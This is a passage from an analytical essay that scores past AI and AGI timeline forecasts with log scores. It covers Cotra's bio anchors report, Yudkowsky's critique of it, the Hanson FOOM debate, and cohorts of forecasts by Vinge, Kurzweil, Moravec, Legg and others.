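Eight of the nine false claims overestimated AI. The exception was also the oldest, a 2023 claim by Taylor, who did the evaluation. Taylor concludes that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, but warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think that AI will soon be impressive.

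True-or-false verdicts are also rather crude. McLau left a 40% chance that no o-series model would solve such a problem, so the log score would penalize that forecast by only 1.3 bits. Whether Amodei's claim was true depends on what he was counting. A reader suggested he might have meant lines of code, but jessicata thought that measure irrelevant, since a simple script can produce endless lines. The evaluation was instead based on code that big technology companies adopted, and its verdict was that AI was writing less than 90% of it in September 2025.

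Some public ledgers are even more selective. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions, and by August only one of the five it had settled was a hit. The State of AI Report, an annual review, publishes about ten predictions a year and grades all of them. Of the 69 made between 2018 and 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Neither record measures how accurate AI forecasters are in general, but the second at least covers all of one group's predictions.

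### Why the tallies and the panels disagree

Some of the contradiction disappears once we compare similar people. Musk and Amodei are company leaders, the one group that Todd found slightly too optimistic. Few of the superforecasters, researchers and members of the public who underestimated progress would publish a claim striking enough for anyone to collect.

Grades also depend on which subjects the claims cover. None of the eleven claims about 2025 was about revenue, which even the bullish forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* put at about half the real figure. Ajeya Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for 2025 had been much too pessimistic about revenue but somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks. *AI 2027* also overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified and slightly underestimated revenue. People who expect fast progress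 can still underestimate some things, but their most quotable claims are more likely to be overestimates.

Even a representative collection of claims can mislead if a scorer checks only those that have come due. As with the catalogue of AGI dates, the first claims to come due tend to be from people who expected the fastest progress, and claims that predict too slow a pace aren't counted until later. Lehmann found the opposite bias on Metaculus, one that makes forecasters look too cautious.

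The scorers also checked at different times, and AI improved a great deal in between. The LessWrong evaluation covers claims about the period through the end of 2025, while Todd wrote in October 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra describes how new results in February 2026 overtook a forecast for the end of 2026 that she had made about two months earlier. She no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

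McLau expected a solution to a Millennium problem in 2025, and OpenAI published one in September 2026, about nine months after the deadline. The AI researchers' median forecast of 2054 was roughly 28 years too late. Yet the tally of claims about 2025 includes McLau's forecast among the failures and could not include the researchers' forecast, because its date was still decades away.

The tally is therefore good evidence that the boldest claims for 2025 were premature, but only weak evidence that people in general expected too much of AI that year. Todd's result is better evidence about forecasters as a whole, because the panels included people whose predictions weren't striking. But it covers a period of unusually fast AI progress, and the same panels might look less cautious after a slower year.

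The next LessWrong evaluation will probably lean the same way as the last, because only about three of the 17 claims about 2026 still to be graded are predictions that AI would fall short of something. David Patterson made one of the others, that there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of 2026.

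## Two forecasters compared: Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published probabilities for when advanced AI would become possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that her method was invalid and her dates too late, but gave no probabilities of his own. People have since argued at length about which of them has the better record. The answer depends mostly on what Yudkowsky's forecast was, which other people have had to infer.

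### Cotra's 2020 report

When Cotra (2020) released the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux" and weren't yet the "institutional view" of Open Philanthropy, where she worked. The report estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which for Cotra meant software that could raise economic growth to 20–30% a year.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. Nobody knew the amount, so she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. One anchor was the computing capacity of a human brain. Another was all the computation that animals' brains had done during evolution. She then forecast how quickly the available computation would grow as companies spent more, chips became cheaper and better algorithms got more out of each calculation. Training becomes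 affordable in the year when the available computation reaches the required amount.

| By | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2036 | 2040 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that training is affordable | 5.2% | 7.7% | 10.6% | 17.4% | about 25% | about 46% | about 78% |

The model's probability of transformative AI reached 50% in 2053, and Cotra's own median was 2050. She also gave a conservative and an aggressive version. According to *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, the conservative version had a median of 2090 and a 2% probability by 2036, while the aggressive version had a median of 2040 and a 45% probability by 2036. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, the aggressive version will score 4.5 bits better than the conservative one, so it matters a great deal that scorers use her best guess.

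A company that can afford to train a system still needs time to build it, so the probabilities of arrival by each date should be a little lower than those in the table. The calculations below leave out this delay, but adding two years for it would change the results only slightly.

### The input that was wrong

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's inputs with what happened. She was close on spending and on the price of computation, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centers. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Overall, she expected the effective computation available for training to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

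Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers couldn't work on it directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Matching an old image classifier was an easy task, and even the paper's rate would have been far too slow for transformative AI.

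John Crox later put newer figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model and got AGI in 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was good and that one bad input had spoiled the result. But 2030 only matches what many people now expect, and nobody knows yet whether it is right.

Daniel Kokotajlo had done something similar much earlier. He changed the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. He called her report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines. One objection is that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the answer comes from the intuitions of whoever fills it in. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

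### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2021) wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* largely as a series of imaginary conversations. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that matching a human brain would take about 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and so expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

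Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how quickly people learn about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power AGI would need at each level of that knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the first from a graph. The second is much harder to measure, and we know almost nothing about the third. An error in any one of them is enough to make the forecast date badly wrong.

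This criticism has held up well. Cotra was close on the first factor and badly wrong on the second, roughly as you would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. The third is still unknown because nobody has built AGI.

Yudkowsky also expected people to find new approaches to AI if the current one was going to take until the 2050s. Alexander thinks no such change has happened, but that Yudkowsky was basically right anyway, because AI could come early through either a new approach or faster progress with the existing one, and the existing one has produced results faster. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from February 2026, argues that there was an important change. AI companies found that models do better if they can compute for longer before answering, so progress no longer depended only on larger training runs. Alexander had considered this and thought it too small to explain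 much of Cotra's error.

Yudkowsky declined to name a year. He thought naming years harmed clear thinking and worried that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. But he conceded that his behavior seemed to reveal "a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050".

### The December 2025 exchange

Yudkowsky reopened the argument four years later with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believed that Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers) had held bad timelines, and that those timelines had controlled funding. His main example was Cotra's report. He asked anyone with evidence against this to share it.

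Yudkowsky thought it was a weak defense of Cotra's forecast that she had allowed some chance of AGI by 2036. He imagined a ship that has hit an iceberg, with one man shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats. A man in a much more expensive suit then stands up and announces that, on his analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking within the week.

Some replies were about what people had believed at the time. One person had run an exercise in 2017 with eight staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose medians for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. This is decent evidence that Cotra's date didn't represent everybody, but a scorer can't use forecasts published eight years after they were made. Others said that much of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety had been aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines than Cotra's, which matters for judging the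 foundation but not her forecast.

Cotra's report also looks bolder next to other forecasts of the time. Her model gives only about a 3% chance by 2030 and 20% by 2050 when its inputs are the superforecasters' median estimates from the 2022 persuasion tournament.

### How much credit does a critic deserve?

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky won because his forecast was much better than Cotra's. Multiplying several rough guesses can give a useful answer if each is off by only about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel. But if one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the result. More than 90% of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor came from nematodes, tiny worms whose brains have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build AGI.

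Alexander argues in defense that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that removing them would barely change the answer. The reply compares this to an economist's forecast of 2.5% growth, with a range that runs from the second coming of Christ to the arrival of helpful aliens. Even if the extremes cancelled out, you would still doubt the 2.5% forecast.

Yudkowsky argued that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things. He had told Cotra which way she was wrong only because it seemed fair for her to ask. He deserves credit for telling her, because anyone who took his advice in 2021 and moved their dates earlier than Cotra's would probably have a better forecast today.

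But his statement by itself gives him very little advantage as a forecast. A median before 2050 means a probability of more than 50% by that year, and Cotra's model gave about 46%. If AGI arrives before 2050, a forecast of 50% beats one of 46% by only 0.12 bits. "I don't know" could score worse than Cotra's model. If it means a 50% chance of AGI over the next hundred years, spread evenly, it gives each year 0.5%. Cotra's model gave about 1.2% to each of 2029 and 2030, so it would win by 1.3 bits if AGI arrived in either year.

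Cotra's defenders also thought it was unfair to criticize her for a clear prediction when Yudkowsky hadn't made one. She had published numbers that anyone could check, while he could wait to see what happened. One commenter added that Yudkowsky had often attacked the 2050 date but had hardly ever objected in public to very early ones. The commenter argued that calling people fools for believing in 2050 would prove very unfair if AGI didn't arrive until after 2037, and that Yudkowsky must therefore have been confident it would come sooner.

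### Working out Yudkowsky's date

People have used these statements to infer his forecast:

- In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 essay on the dispute, describes the offer as not totally serious. Yudkowsky warned that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief, but allowed that people might draw conclusions from it.
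- In December 2021 he gave his "well before 2050".
- In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, he guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here". He added that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten. That child would start in about September 2028.
- In March 2023 he wrote about parents who expected that a daughter now losing her first tooth wouldn't get to grow up.
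- He has bet on the prediction site Manifold that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, at probabilities of up to 40%.

One commenter combined these and got a median of 2029, with a very wide range on both sides. Another used only the 2021 statement and thought it implied a median of about 2040.

Neither reading is very secure. The 2029 reading relies on a half-joking bet and on treating "a fair chance" as 50%. Several of the statements are about extinction, which would presumably come after AGI, or at least after an AI able to cause it. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which is different from both. One commenter guessed that in 2020 she would have put an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy without people at around 2056, six years after her median for transformative AI.

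### Scoring them

The simplest comparisons give small differences in score. One of Cotra's defenders estimated that she had given AGI about a 10% chance of arriving between 2025 and 2036, and that someone with short timelines might have said 40%. If AGI arrives in that period, the second forecast scores two bits better. If Yudkowsky's median was 2040, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then and Cotra's model gave it about 25%, so he scores one bit better if it does. A two-bit advantage matters, but it hardly justifies treating one forecast as obviously right and the other as absurd.

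We can also turn each reading of Yudkowsky's date into probabilities with the wide and narrow conversion rules described earlier, counting from the start of 2022. The table gives his lead over Cotra's model in bits. A minus sign means Cotra's model leads.

| Arrival | Cotra's model | Median 2029, wide | Median 2029, narrow | Median 2040, wide | Median 2040, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029–2030 | 2.5% | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
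| 2031–2032 | 2.9% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 2033–2036 | 6.7% | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 2037–2040 | about 8% | −0.2 | −3.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 2041–2050 | about 21% | −1.5 | −8.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

If Yudkowsky's median was 2029, the claim that Cotra wins if AGI arrives after 2037 is about right under the wide rule. The two tie if it arrives in 2037, and she leads if it arrives in 2038 or later. Under the narrow rule, she leads from 2035. But if Yudkowsky's median was 2040, he stays ahead until about 2043 under the wide rule and until nearly 2050 under the narrow one. Comparing only the medians gives similar answers for the 2029 reading. Medians of 2029 for Yudkowsky and 2050 for Cotra are equally wrong if AGI arrives in mid-2039, measuring the error in years, or in 2036, measuring it proportionally.

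The last column shows that a confident forecast of 2040 would score worse than Cotra's if AGI arrived in the next few years, because it gives only 0.14% to AGI before 2029 and her model gives 5.2%. Yudkowsky's supporters therefore can't defend him with a cautious reading of his date and also claim that he did much better than Cotra if AGI comes in 2028. To claim that, they would need to show that his range was wide. It probably was, since he thought predicting when AGI would arrive was nearly impossible.

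At the end of 2026, Cotra leads by about 0.5 bits on the 2029 reading with the wide rule, because Yudkowsky gave much more probability to years that have now passed without AGI. If AGI arrives before the mid-2030s, Yudkowsky would end up ahead by more than that.

### Cotra's later forecasts

The comparison so far is between Yudkowsky and a report whose forecast Cotra soon revised. In August 2022 she moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She attributed the changes mostly to more thought and discussion rather than to events. By the 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and Erdil, her median for automating remote work was about 2036. More recently, for a milestone weaker than transformative AI, she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032.

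The two forecasts are much closer if we use each person's latest statement as of the end of 2022. On the 2029 reading with the wide rule, Yudkowsky would win by at least one bit if AGI arrived in 2027–2030. They would nearly tie if it arrived in 2031–2036, to which he gave 21% and Cotra gave 20%. She would win by 1.3 bits if it arrived in 2037–2040. If his median was really 2040, it was the same as hers.

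The 2020 report is a fair basis for judging Yudkowsky's criticism, because he was criticizing that report. But it would be unfair to treat it as a summary of Cotra's whole record while letting Yudkowsky's supporters choose among everything he wrote between 2017 and 2023. Yudkowsky's full record would also have to include the early predictions that *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticizes.

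### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did give a number in a dispute with Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on parts of her report. They disagreed about how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said 16% and Christiano said 8%. AI did win gold, so Yudkowsky beat Christiano by one bit under logarithmic scoring. If it hadn't, Christiano would have won by only 0.13 bits.

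The result counts in Yudkowsky's favor, but both men thought the event unlikely, and both did much better than the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament, who gave it 2.3%. Yudkowsky beat the superforecasters by 2.8 bits, and Christiano beat them by 1.8. The bet shouldn't count against Cotra, because the 8% was Christiano's forecast and it concerned one competition rather than transformative AI.

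### The debate with Hanson

Another assessment, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), covers Yudkowsky's 2008–2013 debate with Robin Hanson about self-improving AI. It compares their incidental predictions by whose followers would have been more surprised by what had happened since.

| Yudkowsky's position | Who looked better in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cyc, the hand-built database of common sense, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky, clearly |
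| AI will come before computer emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs will find it hard to share what they have learned | Hanson, clearly |
| Improvements to one AI project won't help others much | Hanson, clearly |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| The right design matters more than accumulated human knowledge | Too unclear to call |

The grader thought Hanson did a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for him. Working from one long document made it harder to pick only the hits or only the misses. But the grader still had to choose which claims to include, and skimmed some parts of the debate.

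Computing power was probably the most important item. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, and that could still be true. But he had also expected progress to come mainly from better algorithms. From 2012 to 2020, the computation used in leading training runs doubled about every six months, and this growth was nearly always key to the improvement. Cotra's report was strongest on this point. Its worst mistake was to underestimate algorithms. Yudkowsky had always emphasized them, although he had expected a few deep insights rather than the steady efficiency gains that came.

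The item on human knowledge was the hardest to grade. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was only a narrow tool. The grader somewhat favored Hanson because he thought language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, were better evidence about general intelligence.

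Yudkowsky later said he had argued in the debate that AI systems would generalize across many subjects, and that GPT-3 had done so with an even simpler design than he expected. The grader searched the text and found no clear version of this argument. The debate also doesn't show when he expected AGI, since his position on that was "I don't know which decade and you don't know either".

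## The ranking recalculated for different groups and years

Yudkowsky declined to name a year when he criticized Cotra's report, but several other well-known predictors gave dates or probabilities, so we can score their forecasts against each period in which AGI might arrive. The scores in this section are new calculations, not published results. They cover three cohorts of forecasts, made in 1993–2000, 2001–2013, and 2014–2021.

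### Forecasts made by 2000

Hans Moravec gave more dates than anyone else here, and they refer to different things. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, by 2028. But in his opening sentence, quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1988), he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, by 2038. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists his 1988 prediction under 2010, roughly when he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's speed. Some readers think the forty-year figure was also about computing power.

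Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that a computer would need to run 100 trillion instructions per second to do the brain's work. He expected home computers to be that fast before 2030, but that date was only for hardware. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with chess and theorem proving as foothills and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction as the highest peaks. He thought the water would cover those peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

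Moravec gave his clearest date a year later in *Rise of the Robots*, where he expected "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being" by 2040. In *Robot* (1999), he gave the same year for human-level intelligence and 2050 for machines surpassing us. We use 2040 because it was his most recent forecast as of the end of 2000 and is about intelligence, not hardware.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained why his predicted dates had kept moving. In 1974 he thought that an effort as large as the Apollo program could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. Nobody funded one, so by the end of the 1970s he was hoping for a smaller effort that would take twenty years. By the mid-1980s he was only extrapolating the falling price of computers.

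Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, said in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. His forecast covered more than AI, since he allowed that the intelligence might come from computer networks, from close links between people and computers, or from biology. In a 2003 note to *Technological Singularity*, a later version of the essay, he still thought the range reasonable.

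Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. In a postscript of March 2008, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that, all things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. We therefore enter his forecast as 40% by the end of 2033, though he never gave that figure.

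According to his publisher, Ray Kurzweil predicted in his books of 1999 and 2005 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes the prediction in the later book, which treats passing the Turing test by the end of the 2020s as the sign of human-level intelligence. His well-known date of 2045 is for the Singularity, by which time he calculated that the computing power built each year would be a billion times that of all human brains. In 1990 he had predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test around 2020, according to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*.

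### Forecasts from 2001 to 2013

Kurzweil belongs in this cohort too, because he repeated his date of 2029 in 2005.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave the most precise forecast in any of the three cohorts. On 31 December 2011 he again kept his prediction for human-level AGI, a lognormal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all mostly learned. That forecast may have been a little early, since DeepMind's Gato, which combined language with games, appeared in 2022.

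*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups conducted in 2012 and 2013, to which 170 of 549 people responded. They were asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, assuming no major disruption to science. These medians exclude people who answered "never", which 4% did for the 50% point and 16.5% for the 90% point.

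Robin Hanson's figure of about 300 years, which we count from the start of 2012, gives the latest date in the comparison. He was already skeptical of hardware forecasts in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), where he objected that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields where researchers already knew they needed faster computers. Many other researchers thought the obstacle in their own work was how much a program knew, and faster computers might not help much with that. But he also wrote that Moravec's article had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about when AI would arrive.

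### Forecasts from 2014 to 2021

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report needs no conversion because her model gave probabilities. The earliest of its published figures quoted in the previous section was 5.2% by 2028. Extending the curve backward gives about 2% by the end of 2025 and 3% by the end of 2026.

*Timeline of AI timelines* supplies two more forecasts. In August 2021 Holden Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) about superintelligence and got 80 responses. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. We treat these shares as probabilities, which is somewhat unfair to the fellows because each had to pick one period and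 couldn't say how unsure they were.

### How the scoring works

We count each forecast from the start of the year the predictor made it, except Legg's, which we count from the start of 2012. If a predictor gave only a date, we use the wide conversion rule, which assumes an 80% chance that the true wait is between a third and three times the one named. If a predictor gave several probabilities, we spread each one evenly over the years it covers. We give every outcome at least a 0.1% chance.

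The four outcomes are arrival in 2026, in 2027–2030, in 2031–2040, and later or never. Arrival in 2026 would require a weak definition of AGI that current systems already meet. For that outcome, we count only 2026 rather than the whole period since the forecast, because someone who expected AGI in 2010 shouldn't get credit for an arrival in 2026.

Each cohort includes a baseline that gives AGI a 2% chance every year, starting in 1999, 2012 or 2020. The baseline requires no knowledge of AI, so a forecast that can't beat it adds little. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses a similar approach to develop a much more careful forecast.

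Vinge's forecast shows the working. Suppose that being "surprised" means he gave a 10% chance to arrival before 2005 and another 10% to arrival after 2030. Those limits were 12 and 38 years away at the start of 1993. A lognormal distribution that fits them has

median = √(12 × 38) ≈ 21.4 years, and σ = ln(38/12) / (2 × 1.2816) ≈ 0.45

This puts the median in 2014. The probability of arrival is 83.3% by the end of 2025, 84.9% by the end of 2026, 90.0% by the end of 2030 and 96.4% by the end of 2040. The probability of arrival in 2027–2030 is therefore 90.0% − 84.9% = 5.1%, and the log score if AGI arrives in those years is log₂(0.051) ≈ −4.3.

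To score the same forecast starting in January 2026, we remove the 83.3% Vinge gave to earlier years and scale up the remaining 16.7% to 100%. His 5.1% becomes 30%, and the score becomes −1.7. The difference of 2.6 bits is his penalty for expecting AGI in years that passed without it.

Legg's median has to be calculated from his mean, which was 16 years away, and his mode, which was 13. For a lognormal distribution, σ² is two thirds of the logarithm of the mean divided by the mode, which gives σ ≈ 0.37 and a median of 14.9 years, near the end of 2026.

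### The scores

In each cell, the first number is the score from the date of the forecast and the second is the score from January 2026. Scores are in bits, and closer to zero is better. They can be compared within a column but not across a row, because the periods have different lengths.

| Cohort | Forecast | Entered as | 2026, weak definition | 2027–2030 | 2031–2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
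| By 2000 | Vinge, 1993 | 80% in 2005–2030 | −6.0 / −3.4 | −4.3 / −1.7 | −4.0 / −1.4 | −4.8 / −2.2 |
| By 2000 | Bostrom, 1998 | 40% by 2033 | −6.1 / −5.6 | −4.2 / −3.7 | −3.1 / −2.6 | −0.9 / −0.4 |
| By 2000 | Moravec, 1999 | 2040 | −6.0 / −5.5 | −4.1 / −3.6 | −3.0 / −2.5 | −1.0 / −0.5 |
| By 2000 | Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | −5.9 / −5.0 | −4.0 / −3.1 | −3.0 / −2.2 | −1.5 / −0.7 |
| By 2000 | Baseline, 1999 | 2% a year | −6.4 / −5.6 | −4.5 / −3.7 | −3.4 / −2.6 | −1.2 / −0.4 |
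| 2001–2013 | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | −5.5 / −4.7 | −3.7 / −2.9 | −2.8 / −2.0 | −1.7 / −0.8 |
| 2001–2013 | Legg, 2011 | Mean 2028, mode 2025 | −3.8 / −2.9 | −2.1 / −1.3 | −2.2 / −1.4 | −4.7 / −3.9 |
| 2001–2013 | Hanson, 2012 | 300 years | −10.0 / −10.0 | −10.0 / −10.0 | −8.6 / −8.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 2001–2013 | Müller and Bostrom survey, 2012–13 | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 | −5.5 / −5.2 | −3.5 / −3.2 | −2.2 / −1.9 | −1.0 / −0.7 |
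| 2001–2013 | Baseline, 2012 | 2% a year | −6.1 / −5.6 | −4.1 / −3.7 | −3.0 / −2.6 | −0.8 / −0.4 |
| 2014–2021 | AAAI fellows, 2016 | 7.5% in 10–25 years | −7.6 / −7.6 | −5.6 / −5.6 | −4.3 / −4.3 | −0.1 / −0.1 |
| 2014–2021 | Cotra, 2020 | Her model's probabilities | −6.6 / −6.6 | −4.4 / −4.4 | −2.5 / −2.5 | −0.4 / −0.4 |
| 2014–2021 | Karnofsky, 2021 | 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 | −7.3 / −7.3 | −5.3 / −5.3 | −3.3 / −3.2 | −0.3 / −0.2 |
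| 2014–2021 | Baseline, 2020 | 2% a year | −5.8 / −5.6 | −3.9 / −3.7 | −2.8 / −2.6 | −0.6 / −0.4 |

If AGI arrives in 2027–2030, Kurzweil ranks first in the earliest cohort, Legg in the middle one, and the 2% baseline in the latest, ahead of everyone who made a forecast. If it arrives after 2040, Bostrom, Hanson and the AAAI fellows rank first.

The difference between the two numbers in each cell is that forecast's penalty so far. Vinge's is 2.6 bits, Kurzweil's about 0.9, Legg's 0.8 and Hanson's almost zero, so Hanson ranks first among these four if only the years up to 2025 count.

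### Four early forecasts with nearly the same score

Kurzweil's first place in the earliest cohort means very little, because the four predictors' scores span only 0.3 bits if AGI arrives in 2027–2030. Kurzweil's forecast gives that period a 6.2% probability, and Vinge's gives it 5.1%.

The wide conversion rule causes much of this. When someone names a date decades away, the rule spreads the probability so thinly that the exact date hardly affects the score. Moravec's 2040 scores only 0.1 bits worse than Kurzweil's 2029. If a scorer mistook Moravec's hardware date for his AGI date and entered 2025, Moravec's score would still be −4.1. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec also sketched a simple model in which a thousand researchers achieve full AI in year 20, or about 2018. Entering that date gives −4.2, and entering 2048 gives −4.3.

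The narrow rule treats predictors' dates as more precise, so the dates affect the scores more. Kurzweil's score rises to −2.6, Bostrom's to −3.0 and Moravec's to −3.3. Kurzweil's lead grows, and Bostrom and Moravec swap places. Moravec's hardware date would now score −2.8, half a bit better than his real forecast, so the same careless mistake would move him from third to second.

Replacing Moravec's 1999 forecast with his 1988 one lowers his score under the wide rule from −4.1 to −4.5, even though the 1988 date of 2028 falls inside the period and the 1999 date of 2040 does not. He made the earlier forecast 40 years ahead of its date, so the rule spreads it about as widely as the later one, and some of its probability falls on the extra years from 1988 to 1998. That drops him from second place to last among the four. The other dates from his 1988 book score no better, with 2038 at −4.5 and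 2010 at −4.8. Under the narrow rule, though, the 1988 date of 2028 scores −3.0, slightly better than his 1999 forecast. His place therefore depends on which forecast and which rule are used, and neither choice has anything to do with how good his judgment was.

Kurzweil's rank also depends on using his latest statement. His 1990 date of about 2020 scores −4.5, which would put him last. His score improved from −4.0 to −3.7 when he repeated his 2029 date in 2005, because the rule treats predictions of shorter waits as more precise.

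The four forecasts aren't independent either. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom all estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain, then extrapolated hardware trends to predict when computers would reach that speed. Vinge relied largely on the same trends, and most participants at a 1992 workshop he described agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. If AGI arrives in 2028, all four forecasts will look good mostly because they share one good idea.

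Their forecasts also depended on software. Bostrom noted in 2005 that a supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, and that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He had expected the software to come from neuroscience, perhaps by 2012, as researchers worked out how the brain learns. He thought backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, didn't scale well, but companies now use it to train their largest models. Kurzweil had also expected software to come from studying the brain, and AI Impacts complained that he never showed it would be ready at the same time as the hardware. So the arrival of AGI in the late 2020s would support their view that computing power mattered most, but not their account of how the software would be developed.

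### Vinge can be first or last

Vinge's score depends more on the method than anyone else's. If AGI arrives in 2027–2030, he ranks last of the four in his cohort when we score from 1993, but first by 1.4 bits when we score from January 2026.

This is because he had put only about 17% of his probability after 2025. Scoring from January 2026 removes the 83% he was wrong about, and most of the remaining 17% falls before the mid-2030s because he was so confident that the wait would be short. The score from January 2026 is therefore the wrong one for judging who had the better forecast in the 1990s.

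But Vinge can also win over the full window. The lognormal curve puts most of his probability before 2020, which he never said. If we spread the 80% evenly over 2005–2030, he gives about 3% to each year and 12% to 2027–2030. His score becomes −3.0, which is a full bit better than Kurzweil's under the wide rule but slightly worse than under the narrow one. We can't tell from Vinge's sentence which shape he had in mind.

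The meaning of "surprised" matters much less over the full window. With the lognormal curve, he scores −4.6 if it means 5% on each side instead of 10%, and −4.5 if it means 25%. His rank in this cohort therefore depends mostly on the curve a scorer picks, and it would be unfair to quote it as evidence for or against him.

### Legg's lead in the middle cohort

Legg's result is more solid if AGI arrives soon. He gave a 24% probability to AGI arriving in 2027–2030, compared with 9% in the expert survey and 8% in Kurzweil's 2005 forecast. If it arrives in those years, Legg would score 1.4 bits higher than the survey.

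Part of Legg's lead comes from having stated a distribution, since he gets full credit for its being fairly narrow. Kurzweil named only a year, so he is assigned a wide spread that he might not have chosen. Under the narrow rule, Kurzweil's 2005 forecast scores −2.3, almost as good as Legg's −2.1. If Legg had written only "2028", he would have scored −3.2 under the wide rule, still slightly ahead of the survey. He stays first under each of these changes, but his lead over Kurzweil ranges from 0.2 to 1.6 bits.

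Legg's lead doesn't last if AGI takes longer. If it arrives in 2031–2040, he practically ties with the survey over the full window, and Kurzweil comes first under the narrow rule. If it arrives after 2040, Legg scores −4.7, because he gave that only about a 4% chance. He took a risk by committing to earlier dates, and the log score should reward or penalize him for it.

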